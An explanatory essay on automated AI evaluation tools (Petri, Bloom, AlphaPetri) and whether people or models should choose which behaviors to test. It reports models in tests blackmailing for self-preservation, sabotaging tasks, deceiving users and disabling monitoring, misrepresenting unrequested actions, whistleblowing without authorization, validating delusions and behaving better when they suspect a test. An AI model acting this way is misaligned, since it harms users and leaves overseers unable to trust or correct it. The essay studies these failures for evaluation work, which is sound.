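# Choosing what behaviors to test for when AI evaluation is automated

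## What automated evaluation does and what it leaves to be chosen

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves, or of what it can do, under conditions that the tester controls. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The results inform decisions about release, access and what to fix in the next round of training. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. They invented test situations, ran them and read the results. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of it. One model can now write hundreds of test conversations and play the user in them, while another grades the results. The behaviors to test still have to be chosen, and it is an open question whether a person needs to choose them.

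### From a worry to a score

An evaluation usually starts from a decision that somebody has to make. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a practitioners' guide from the firm Pattern Labs, puts the decision first because it settles what is in scope. The threat model comes next. It describes who or what could cause which harm, by what route and under what conditions, and it determines which tests are needed. In the guide's running example, a decision maker must allow or forbid an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. If this person worries only about insiders, developers who already work at the sites, there is little point in testing whether the system can scout a network from outside, since an employee already knows the network. The skill worth testing is moving between machines inside the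 network without setting off standard security software. If the state has no nuclear plants, no test needs to include one.

That guide deals with dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for an attacker. Many newer evaluations instead test how a model behaves when someone uses it. The order of work is much the same, but the capability is replaced by a behavior definition, which is a written description of the behavior a test should detect, such as "validates a user's delusions".

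The threat model behind that definition might be that a man who believes strangers are sending him coded messages talks to a chatbot about it every night, and stops his treatment because the chatbot agrees with him. The definition has to describe the chatbot's behavior clearly enough that someone reading transcripts can recognize it, and has to cover borderline cases, such as whether it counts if the chatbot plays along in a piece of fiction. Somebody then writes scenarios based on the definition. Each scenario specifies who the user is, what they want, what instructions the operator has given the chatbot, and which tools, if any, it can use.

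In an automated evaluation, a model called the auditor tests another model, the target. The auditor plays the user and makes up the replies of any email system or database that the target tries to use. The automated evaluator builds its scenarios from a text called the seed, which a person or a model may write. Seeds range from a sentence that names a behavior to a long description of one situation. One complete run of a scenario with the target is a rollout. A model called the judge scores the transcript of each rollout. The elicitation rate is the share of rollouts in which the judge scores the behavior above a set threshold, say 7 out of 10.

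The last step is to interpret the results. An elicitation rate measures how often a behavior appeared when the auditor was trying to provoke it, so a rate of 12% does not mean that 12% of users will encounter the behavior. The rate is more useful for comparing models or choosing transcripts for a person to read. What rate is too high depends on the decision the evaluation was set up to inform. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on such thresholds while they design the test, because a dispute does far more damage once the results are in.

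An evaluation that covers many behaviors at once often scores against a taxonomy, which is a fixed list of misbehavior categories. An unlisted failure is one that no category, seed or judge instruction named before someone found it.

### The steps that models now perform

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a testing tool named Petri, with a diagram showing which steps of an evaluation people did and which were automated at the time. In both the manual and the automated process, people begin by choosing a hypothesis (the example is "Do models blackmail to preserve goals?") and designing scenarios. Automation takes over the next four steps: building the simulated environment, running the target model, reading the transcripts and adding up the results.

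Scenario design has since been at least partly automated too. Bloom, a second tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios from a behavior definition. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which combines the two tools, also generates the scoring dimensions for the chosen behavior, so the user doesn't have to write the scenarios or the scoring scheme by hand.

Automated evaluation is now ordinary practice. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two September 2026 models describes tens of thousands of generated test transcripts, of which experts read hundreds, so most of the transcripts must have been read closely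 only by a model.

Other researchers divide the work in similar ways. In *CuBEs* (2026), a set of culturally situated tests, models write the scenarios, simulate the users and judge the results. The researchers compared candidate models for these roles. Human annotators, comparing scenarios in pairs, preferred those written by claude-sonnet-4.5 in 32 of 40 comparisons and those by deepseek-v3 in 20 of 40. For the simulated user, the researchers tried seven models in three-turn conversations to see which was best at eliciting five given behaviors from a panel of targets. They chose one in the lowest price tier that performed nearly as well as the best.

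*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concerns conversations with people in emotional difficulty. A model wrote 30 scenarios for each type of situation. Judge models then screened out any that contained errors, repeated an earlier scenario or nudged the target toward a particular piece of advice. The researchers wrote the scoring dimensions themselves, so people still decided what the scores would measure.

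### Who chooses

The case for having people choose which behaviors to test starts from the fact that a generator needs a behavior as input. Given "validates a user's delusions", it will produce a hundred scenarios, or ten thousand, all about delusions. These are very unlikely to reveal that the same model deletes files it should have kept. The auditor steers toward the defined behavior and the judge scores for it, so neither fills a gap in the definition. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool as being for measurement "once you know what behavior you want to study". On this argument, generators multiply tests of a behavior but do not choose it, so a clean result depends partly on which behaviors were listed. A clean result from ten thousand transcripts may even mislead more than one from a hundred, because it looks like strong evidence of safety even if nobody thought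 of the behavior that will later cause trouble.

The same worry applies to red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams may miss important classes of risk, and finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

People also have to keep revising the list of behaviors to test. The red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) typically began with what the study calls "hypothesizing the risks". When the engineers defending a system know the risk categories in advance, they often strengthen the system against those categories, which makes attacks drawn from them much less effective. Anthropic has also acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too recent for a benchmark to exist.

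There is another reason for people to choose the tests, and it would hold even if models became much better at choosing them. Testing time is limited, so choosing tests means deciding whose possible harm to investigate first. A company or regulator has to answer for that decision and may not want to leave it to a model closely related to the one being tested.

The opposing view is that models can choose what to test, because people come up with tests mostly by reading. They read the product's specification, reports of past incidents, user complaints and other laboratories' papers, and ask what could go wrong. A model can read far more of this material than any team could, as well as the user conversations in which a failure may already be happening. If that is all choosing involves, the human list is simply a bottleneck. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's procedure,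 reports about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions for 2,300 test sessions per model, so each description yields only two sessions.

Some tools already partly automate the choice of what to test. Microsoft's ASSERT, for example, turns plain-language requirements into test scenarios, datasets, metrics and scorecards. People write the requirements, but they may not make the whole choice, because a requirement such as "be honest about what you have done" covers many failures that its author never pictured. If a model derives from it a test for falsely claiming to have run software checks, the model has contributed to the choice. How much it has contributed depends on how general the requirement was, and there is no sharp line between generating more tests from a requirement and choosing what to test.

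Anthropic gave a Claude model a near-final draft of its September 2026 assessment, along with access to much of the company's internal discussion, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model pointed out that the published list of blind spots in the automated tests omitted some gaps, such as thin scenario coverage for certain rare but serious behaviors. Staff had already identified those gaps. This is a small piece of evidence that a model can usefully find omissions by comparing documents. The model did not come up with a behavior that nobody at the company had considered, but the task did not ask it to.

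"Choosing" here covers three abilities: proposing candidate behaviors, prioritizing them by deciding which matter, and recognizing when an observed behavior is a problem. A model may have one of these abilities without another.

Proposing behaviors to test is probably the easiest part to automate, at least in bulk. A current model can list five hundred ways for a chatbot to go wrong. It is harder to know whether the list includes the one that turns out to matter, and such a long list leaves more prioritizing to do. For dangerous capabilities, Gekker and colleagues would prioritize those that are bottlenecks for attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let an attack scale up. A model could apply such rules, but someone would still have to decide whether they are the right ones, and it is not obvious what comparable rule would rank flattery against lost files.

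Recognizing a behavior happens later, when there is a transcript to read. If a chatbot praises every question it gets, a judge instructed to score deception may correctly give the transcript a low score and not mention the praise. A human reader with no instructions might find the habit odd, or might like it, so people aren't guaranteed to succeed either.

Researchers can measure some of these abilities by planting a quirk in a model, which gives them a known answer to test auditing methods against. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides 56 such models, with hidden quirks that include opposition to AI regulation and excessive deference to users. An auditor that finds the quirk has arrived at the right hypothesis without a hint. The test hardly measures the ability to prioritize, because the researchers decided beforehand which quirk would count.

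### How far numbers can stand in for choice

If models can run tests in enormous numbers, perhaps the choice matters less: test widely enough and the failures will turn up. Some arithmetic shows how far this works. Suppose that each rollout shows a behavior with probability $p$, that rollouts are independent, and that the judge recognizes the behavior whenever it appears. One rollout misses it with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ rollouts miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

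$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real model.

| Situation | Chance per rollout ($p$) | Rollouts ($n$) | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios aim at the behavior | 2% | 100 | about 87% |
| Scenarios reach it only by accident | 0.01% | 1,000 | about 10% |
| Scenarios reach it only by accident | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 63% |
| Judge has no way to recognize it | any | any | 0 |

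$p$ can drop from 2% to 0.01% without any change in the target. Suppose the target validates delusions in 2% of conversations with a deluded user, and one undirected scenario in 200 happens to contain such a user. Then $p$ for an undirected search is 2% divided by 200, or 0.01%. A hundred rollouts aimed at this behavior have an 87% chance of showing it at least once, and an undirected search needs about 20,000 rollouts to match that. Having the right behavior on the list cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of 200 in this example. That is a large saving, but a large developer may have enough compute to run the undirected search.

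Small probabilities matter because deployment is so much larger than testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion. The paper's general formula, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, gives each query its own probability, and reduces to the simpler formula above when all the probabilities are equal.

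Researchers can also estimate how often a behavior will occur without running all those rollouts. They measure how likely each query in a small sample is to produce the behavior, fit a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 samples to forecast misuse risks at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They can therefore anticipate a behavior that never appeared in the test. But they must first choose the behavior and supply a yes-or-no criterion for each output, such as whether it contains working instructions for making chlorine gas.

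The assumption of independence is also generous, because a generator that keeps returning to the same few ideas tests less than its number of rollouts suggests. Suppose that the 10,000 undirected rollouts come from only 50 scenarios, each repeated 200 times. The chance that at least one of the 50 contains a deluded user is $1-(0.995)^{50}$, or about 22%, and repeating the scenarios doesn't raise it. Results can also depend heavily on the scenario. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently drew out the behavior and others consistently failed to.

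The chance of detection also depends on the judge. If the judge catches only a fraction $r$ of the cases it sees, $p$ in the formula becomes $rp$. A judge that misses half of them lowers the 87% in the first row to about 63%, which more rollouts can make up for. If the judge scores only a fixed taxonomy, $r=0$ for any failure not on the list, and no number of rollouts will detect it.

Running more rollouts therefore only partly replaces choosing which behaviors to test for, and how much it does so depends on how open-ended the judge's instructions are. Telling the judge to flag anything strange raises $r$ above zero for behaviors that nobody listed, but it also causes false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, then in 10,000 rollouts it will flag about 100 harmless transcripts and, at $p=0.01\%$, an average of at most one real case. Someone then has to review the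 flagged transcripts to find any that show a problem.

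## Bloom: generating tests from a written behavior definition

Anthropic open-sourced Bloom, its tool for generating tests from a behavior definition, in December 2025. Bloom is useful for studying how people and models divide the work, because Gupta and colleagues published the definitions, examples and settings behind their results. Models do nearly all of the writing, but the short text that people supply affects every later step.

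### What the researcher supplies

Bloom's seed is a configuration file containing the behavior definition, any example transcripts, and settings such as the number of scenarios, the maximum number of turns, whether the target has tools, and which model performs each stage. Another setting, diversity, controls how much the scenarios vary. At a diversity of 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ideas and four altered versions of each. Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed along with any result.

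In understanding, the first of Bloom's four stages, a model reads the definition and examples, then writes a longer explanation of what the behavior is, how it might arise and why it is worth studying. Later stages reuse this text, partly because a model that knows the purpose is less likely to refuse to provoke harmful behavior. In the ideation stage, a model writes the scenarios, each with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the target) and an example of how the behavior might appear.

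The auditor then carries out the rollouts, adapting to what the target does. A rollout ends at the turn limit, or earlier if the auditor decides that the behavior has appeared. In the judgment stage, the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behavior and, if the researcher wants, for secondary qualities such as realism. Another model, the meta-judge, reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole suite.

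Researchers do most of their work before the full run. After writing the definition, they generate a few sample tests, read them, and revise the definition, settings or prompts until the samples capture what they meant. Meridian Labs' version of Bloom also lets people intervene between stages, for example to correct the explanation, delete an unrealistic scenario or rewrite the scoring rubric.

Bloom's documentation recommends definitions that describe what a reader would see in a transcript and the limits of the behavior. A definition can still be brief. The built-in one for emotional bonding uses two sentences to describe an assistant that secretly wants the user to become attached to it. Bloom comes with more than 20 such definitions, so a user can run an evaluation without writing one. A user who does this leaves much of the choice of what to test to whoever compiled the list.

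### Delusional sycophancy, from definition to score

Delusional sycophancy was one of four behaviors in Bloom's first published benchmarks. The definition covers an AI that "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs" instead of bringing the conversation back to reality or offering suitable guidance. Gupta and colleagues added two real-world examples of health-related sycophancy. They chose five-turn conversations and did not let the target model reason before answering, although they had found in other experiments that reasoning notably affects the results.

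One of Bloom's illustrations is a user who believes in a telepathic connection with a pet. In a scenario based on it, the auditor might play a woman who lives alone and says that her cat warns her about the neighbors. By the fourth turn, she has stopped speaking to one of them on the cat's advice. If the target asks what else the cat has told her and treats the answer as information, the judge might score the transcript 9. If the target kindly tells her that cats can't send thoughts and asks how she has been sleeping, the score might be 1. The benchmarks count only scores of 7 or higher toward the elicitation rate, so a 6, for a target that hedges but plays along, has the same effect on the rate as a 1.

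The other three behaviors were self-preservation, self-preferential bias (a model favoring itself when it should judge neutrally) and instructed long-horizon sabotage. For each behavior and each of 16 models, Bloom generated three suites of 100 rollouts, or 19,200 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 performed every stage. The benchmarks took a few days to conceive, refine and generate. On delusional sycophancy, the chart in Anthropic's announcement shows rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

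The low Claude figures may understate how often these models misbehave with real users. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 repeatedly showed signs of recognizing that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. But test awareness can't fully explain low scores. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost as low without recurring signs of it, and Grok 4 showed such signs but still had a rate of at least 43% on every behavior.

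Bloom was fast partly because researchers had already built evaluations for all four behaviors. The two sabotage examples came from SHADE-Arena, a set of 17 environments in which AI agents try to sabotage a task unnoticed. The self-preservation example was a blackmail transcript from an earlier study of agents in simulated companies, and the test format for self-preferential bias came from a Claude system card.

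The definition also determines what a score means. In the sabotage benchmark, the target's system prompt orders it to secretly pursue a harmful side goal. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models could and would carry out such an order, so a high sabotage rate is no evidence that a model would sabotage its user unprompted.

The definition of delusional sycophancy leaves more room for interpretation. For *CuBEs*, which used a slightly longer version, annotators from 12 countries considered whether an assistant validates a belief by helping with a practical task that rests on it. In one test dialogue, the assistant rejects *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness, and names medical causes first, but agrees to note a visit alongside the symptoms in a log for a physician. Annotators in every country leaned toward leniency on delusional sycophancy, but only one of 11 questions about where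 the various behaviors begin and end received the same majority answer in every country.

If the definition does not settle a case, the judge model has to. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), an extension of Bloom that searches harder for rare behavior, applied each behavior's judge to transcripts from tests of the other behaviors. The judges rarely flagged these transcripts, except for the judge for reinforcing delusions, which flagged too many, probably because its criteria were too loose.

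### What the validation tested

Nobody knows how often a production model validates delusions, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rate to check Bloom against. They instead planted behaviors, using a system prompt to make a Claude model display one of ten quirks, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on. They then compared this version with the ordinary model three times, using 50 rollouts of each, both with and without example transcripts.

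Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, and the examples made little difference. For a habit of defending the dignity of inanimate objects, the elicitation rate was near 0% in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one did.

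This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behavior if it has an accurate description. It doesn't show that Bloom can discover an unknown behavior, because the researchers gave it the exact text they had used to plant the quirk. They hid the planted instructions from the auditor and the judge so that neither could identify the altered model from its system prompt, but both already had the same description as their definition of the behavior. A researcher who suspects a fault in a real model has no such text, and a slightly inaccurate definition may produce scenarios that miss the fault.

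An earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), tested agents on both kinds of task. One agent built evaluations for behaviors that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its evaluation distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. A red-teaming agent, which wasn't given a behavior to look for, found seven of ten planted behaviors.

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 scored 0.47. The researchers had refined the judge's prompts partly on the mistakes of the two leading Claude models, which probably helped those models. The sample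 is also small, with 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviors, or three to four per behavior on average. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from a little over 0.7 to a little over 0.9.

A judge can rank transcripts well and still give an inaccurate elicitation rate. If it scored every transcript two points too low, its correlation would stay at 0.86, but 7s and 8s would become 5s and 6s, and the rate would fall. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the low and high ends, which is reassuring because the elicitation rate depends on a score threshold.

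In *Pressure Reveals Character*, a benchmark that uses parts of Bloom, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared their judge with human raters. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the raters' scores. But when the judge and the raters marked which listed faults a transcript contained, they rarely marked the same ones. The overlap was 0.11, where 1 is perfect overlap. Ambiguous criteria or an awkward annotation interface may be partly responsible, but a judge can apparently give a transcript the same score as a person without recognizing the same problem.

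### How the setup changes the result

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much the scenarios depend on which model writes them. They had four models each write 100 political questions from OpenAI's definition of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. When they gave the ideation model web search and pointed it to the two main American parties' websites, it wrote mostly neutral policy questions. Under the same definition, a target that is even-handed on neutral questions but takes sides on charged ones could therefore look better in GPT-5's suite than in Grok 4's.

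*CuBEs* found that the user's country had a large effect on political bias scores, although the definition of political bias does not mention it. When the researchers named no country, the political tests reflected the American divide between conservatives and progressives. Naming countries brought in other disputes, including religious and colonial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when no country was named, and 2.72 across the twelve named countries. Kimi K2's score for instructed sabotage rose from 4.67 to 8.31 when countries were named, although sabotage has no obvious connection with nationality. Each no-country figure is an average of only nine rollouts. The size of Kimi K2's change is very uncertain, but the 95% interval for Claude's drop runs from 5.3 to 6.8 points.

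Example transcripts can change what a test measures. In the system-card format for self-preferential bias, the target picks the best of several items, one of which is labeled as written by the target. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote looser scenarios. In one, the target ranks three anonymous research abstracts, one of which describes a training method similar to Claude's. Both are reasonable tests of self-preference, but a model could favor items labeled as its own without favoring methods that resemble its own. One example in the labeled format raised the measured bias, and further examples added little.

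The settings also affected which models looked worst. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias under different settings, and measured how well the rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's $W$. If $m$ settings each rank $n$ models, $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

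$W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank sum. It was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across four levels of evaluator reasoning effort. Random rankings would produce a $W$ of 0.38 or higher about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every configuration, so the top result was fairly stable. But Sonnet 4.5 must have tied with another model or lost first place at one or more of the four effort levels, because otherwise $W$ would have been at least 0.6.

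The choice of auditor can hide a behavior almost completely. The model with the planted pep scored about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. Skapars and Manino found a similar effect when they added a stronger search to Bloom. Under standard Bloom, one small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, looked more than 30 points safer than another, Llama-3.2-3B, on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice. The two looked equally unsafe under the stronger search.

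### Choices within the definition

Anthropic designed Bloom to measure behaviors that users have already defined, not to discover new kinds of failure. Gupta and colleagues recommend finding examples of a behavior with Petri, the exploratory companion tool, before measuring it with Bloom.

Within a chosen behavior, though, the ideation stage determines which scenarios are tested. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of whether AI assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories, gave Bloom a description of an assistant that may give harmful advice in safety-critical situations after a rude message. Bloom generated 12 scenarios in six fields. They included insulin dosage, a circuit breaker that keeps tripping, and the right adhesive for a bathroom floor, which a person writing the list might well not have thought of. Another scenario, reviving a sourdough starter, has little to do with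 safety.

Petrova and Burden chose 37 behaviors themselves, drawing on recorded incidents, red-teaming experience and the research literature. Bloom's first two stages then generated some of the scenarios, and people reviewed every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the definition. The list of behaviors may still be incomplete. Petrova and Burden point out that in-house red teams tend to favor categories of harm that developers came up with over those that users might name.

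Bloom's meta-judge also does a little prioritizing. When Gupta and colleagues asked it to relate its findings to the current risks from misaligned AI, it rated the planted habit of defending inanimate objects a moderate risk. The experiment had no reference rating to check this against. The meta-judge's reports generally described the altered and ordinary models differently, which is some evidence that it can summarize behavior.

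Generating more scenarios may not fill the gaps that ideation leaves. In the political experiment, the researchers classified the questions as opinion, policy or cultural. No configuration produced many cultural questions, whichever model wrote them. More generally, Skapars and Manino write that a scenario that the auditor "cannot imagine goes unaudited".

A person who has already noticed a behavior needs to write very little to test for it. One of the eight behaviors in Skapars and Manino's experiments was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, and Bloom generated 100 scenarios for it from a one-sentence description. They knew to describe this behavior because OpenAI had found it in ChatGPT and published an account in April 2026.

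## Petri and AlphaPetri: human-written and machine-evolved scenarios

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) came out two months before Bloom and has a broader scope. It takes a long list of different seeds and shows how a model responds to each, so it is more likely than Bloom to find a failure that nobody planned to look for. People wrote the seeds that Anthropic released with Petri. AlphaPetri, a later proposal, has models write them through a process that imitates evolution.

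### What people write for Petri

A Petri seed is usually a short paragraph of instructions to the auditor. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, gives the example of a seed about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. When the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. For instance, if the target urges the manic user to sleep on his plan to sell the house, the auditor might go back a turn and have him add that his sister has already agreed to the sale.

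The judge then reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it on a list of dimensions, which are written descriptions of things to look for, such as deceiving the user. By default, the judge applies the whole list to every transcript, so a conversation that began with a seed about self-preservation can also get a high score for deception. Petri can therefore catch more unexpected behaviors than a test with a single definition.

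People also wrote the list of dimensions. The version in Petri's *Core Concepts*, an early guide to the tool, includes blackmail, leaking information and bias toward the target's own developer. It also includes extreme gratitude and spiritual proclamations, probably because someone had already seen a model do such things. Two dimensions are catch-alls. "Concerning" covers anything dangerous that the target does or implies it would do, and "bizarre" covers strange and unexpected turns in the conversation.

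A few seeds name no behavior. One instructs the auditor to find out what secrets the target is hiding. Another has the auditor write only in up and down arrows, without specifying what might go wrong. But the guide generally recommends writing specific seeds that test one main concern.

### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on the overall score for misaligned behavior, which runs from 0 to 1, at about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others did worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. An outside summary of Anthropic's technical report *Petri* also says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, including by disabling monitoring systems.

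The scores for encouraging a user's delusions were far lower. No model averaged above 0.03, although Gemini 2.5 Pro later had a rate of 88% in Bloom's benchmark for delusional sycophancy. The two tools calculate their results differently, but the mix of seeds probably explains much of the gap, because Petri averages each dimension over all its seeds. Suppose only three of the 111 seeds involved a deluded user. A model that got the maximum score on those three and zero on the rest would average 3/111, or about 0.03. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a behavior, and that this number is "largely arbitrary".

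Anthropic looked most closely at whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. The auditor placed each target in a fictional organization as an autonomous agent with a routine task, such as summarizing documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. The researchers removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Targets blew the whistle much less often when their system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the leadership was not complicit. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistleblowing score in the original scenarios, at about 0.8. GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 0.25, and its score fell below 0.05 when it had less freedom to act.

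Some models even reported plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar story in which an employee discovers a secret and exposes it.

Whistleblowing was already a listed failure. Anthropic had described it in the system card for Claude 4, and the judge had a dimension for it. The reports of harmless conduct were more surprising, but they came from a deliberate test. The researchers had suspected that the seriousness of the wrongdoing might matter, and Petri let them test this easily by running versions of the scenarios they had written with no wrongdoing.

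### How far Petri can surface something unplanned

The open-ended seeds and catch-all dimensions give Petri some ability to find unlisted failures. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on this in AuditBench, where an agent must identify a model's hidden quirk. In one version, they ran 106 of Petri's default seeds three times each on every model, which produced about 318 transcripts per model. They gave the agent the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for "concerning" and "bizarre". The method requires no guess about the quirk, but it can easily miss one that seems neither dangerous nor odd. For example, transcripts from a model that slightly favors one brand of running shoe may never reach the top 50.

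*Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of models with planted preferences, reports that Petri's default setup detects too few of these preferences, because the seeds don't test for them and none of the judge's 38 dimensions covers them. The researchers wrote five seeds of their own and a new scoring procedure, but kept Petri's auditor agent and tools. They also told the auditor to ask short, separate questions, since a slight preference tends to get lost in a long conversation. Petri could run the right test, but only after people had decided to look for hidden preferences.

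Even when the scores point to a problem, they may not show what it is. In the January 2026 results, Grok 4 had an elevated score for deceiving users. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when questioned. The judge scored unrequested action and deception as separate dimensions, and the researchers saw from the transcripts how the two were connected.

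Another Anthropic exercise tested whether the company's pre-release audit could identify models that were trying to sabotage its work. Anthropic reported that the automated auditing agent alone surfaced only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced transcripts that revealed the other two, but neither its scores nor its report singled them out. A human auditor who read some of the transcripts supplied the additional evidence needed to catch them.

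### Whether models can invent the scenarios

According to the outside summary, Anthropic's technical report on Petri lists among the tool's limitations that current models struggle to invent realistic scenarios from scratch, and that people must come up with the hypotheses and validate the results. The second limitation does not follow from the first, because a model that writes unconvincing office emails might still have a good idea about what to test. The assessment dates from autumn 2025, and newer models may do better.

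Choosing what to test was still mostly human work when Anthropic added 70 seeds in January 2026, bringing the total to 181. The new seeds cover situations such as collusion between AI agents, or a target that holds private information that could clear someone of blame. Anthropic's researchers spent most of their time brainstorming possible behaviors and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then drafted seeds, ran them on a few models and revised them after reading the transcripts.

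People also rewrote the older seeds, because vague instructions had led the auditor to fill the gaps with implausible details. Anthropic also added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves for realism and has the auditor redo any that look unrealistic. Among Claude targets, the automated check alone reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 37.2%, compared with 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone. Using both reduced them by 47.3%.

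By August 2026, some researchers were leaving the scenario entirely to the auditor, though people still chose each failure to test for. Each seed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) contains a failure, the dimension that measures it, and an instruction to invent a new scenario. To test for jailbreaks, for example, the auditor has to come up with its own way to disguise a harmful request.

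Short seeds leave many decisions to the auditor, so two runs of the same seed can differ greatly. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* warns that a misaligned action may appear in only 5% of rollouts. In the January 2026 comparison, Anthropic ran each seed twice per target, once with each of two auditors. At a 5% rate, two runs have about a 10% chance of showing the action at least once, so an evaluation can include the right seed and still miss the failure.

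By early May 2026, Anthropic had handed Petri's development over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that others would trust its results. Version 3.0, released at the same time, has an add-on called Dish that can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. Meridian now maintains the default lists of more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, and users can replace any seed or dimension with their own.

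### AlphaPetri's evolutionary search

*AlphaPetri* proposes having models write the seeds. An automated filter on the online forum LessWrong rejected it under the site's rule against AI-written posts. It argues that seeds written by people are expensive and can't keep up with how fast models and their defenses change. It also argues that these seeds reflect their writers' assumptions, so a test suite misses what its writers overlook. Anthropic's description of its brainstorming lends this some support, since researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues may well overlook the same things.

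AlphaPetri borrows its method from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best versions. AlphaPetri does this with seeds. Generator models propose new seeds, mostly by altering or combining earlier ones, and use techniques from psychology such as giving the target a role. Each candidate goes through a realism check, a short trial audit and then a full Petri audit. The system gives each candidate a fitness score and picks high scorers as parents for the next generation. It also keeps an archive of varied seeds and makes more random changes when progress stalls.

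Fitness depends mainly on whether the seed drew out misbehavior. To stop the search from producing endless versions of one successful trick, the system penalizes duplicates and adds bonuses for novelty and for triggering rare behaviors. In simplified form, the fitness of a seed $s$ is

$$F(s)=A(s)+\lambda_1 N(s)+\lambda_2\sum_{d\in T(s)} r_d,\qquad r_d=1-\frac{n_d}{n}.$$

$A(s)$ measures the seed's success and $N(s)$ its novelty. $T(s)$ is the set of Petri's dimensions that the seed triggers, and the $\lambda$s set the size of the bonuses. The rarity $r_d$ of a dimension is high when few of the $n$ seeds so far have triggered it. If 30 of 40 seeds have triggered deception and 2 have triggered blackmail, deception has a rarity of 0.25 and blackmail 0.95, so the next seed that triggers blackmail gets a much larger bonus than one that triggers deception.

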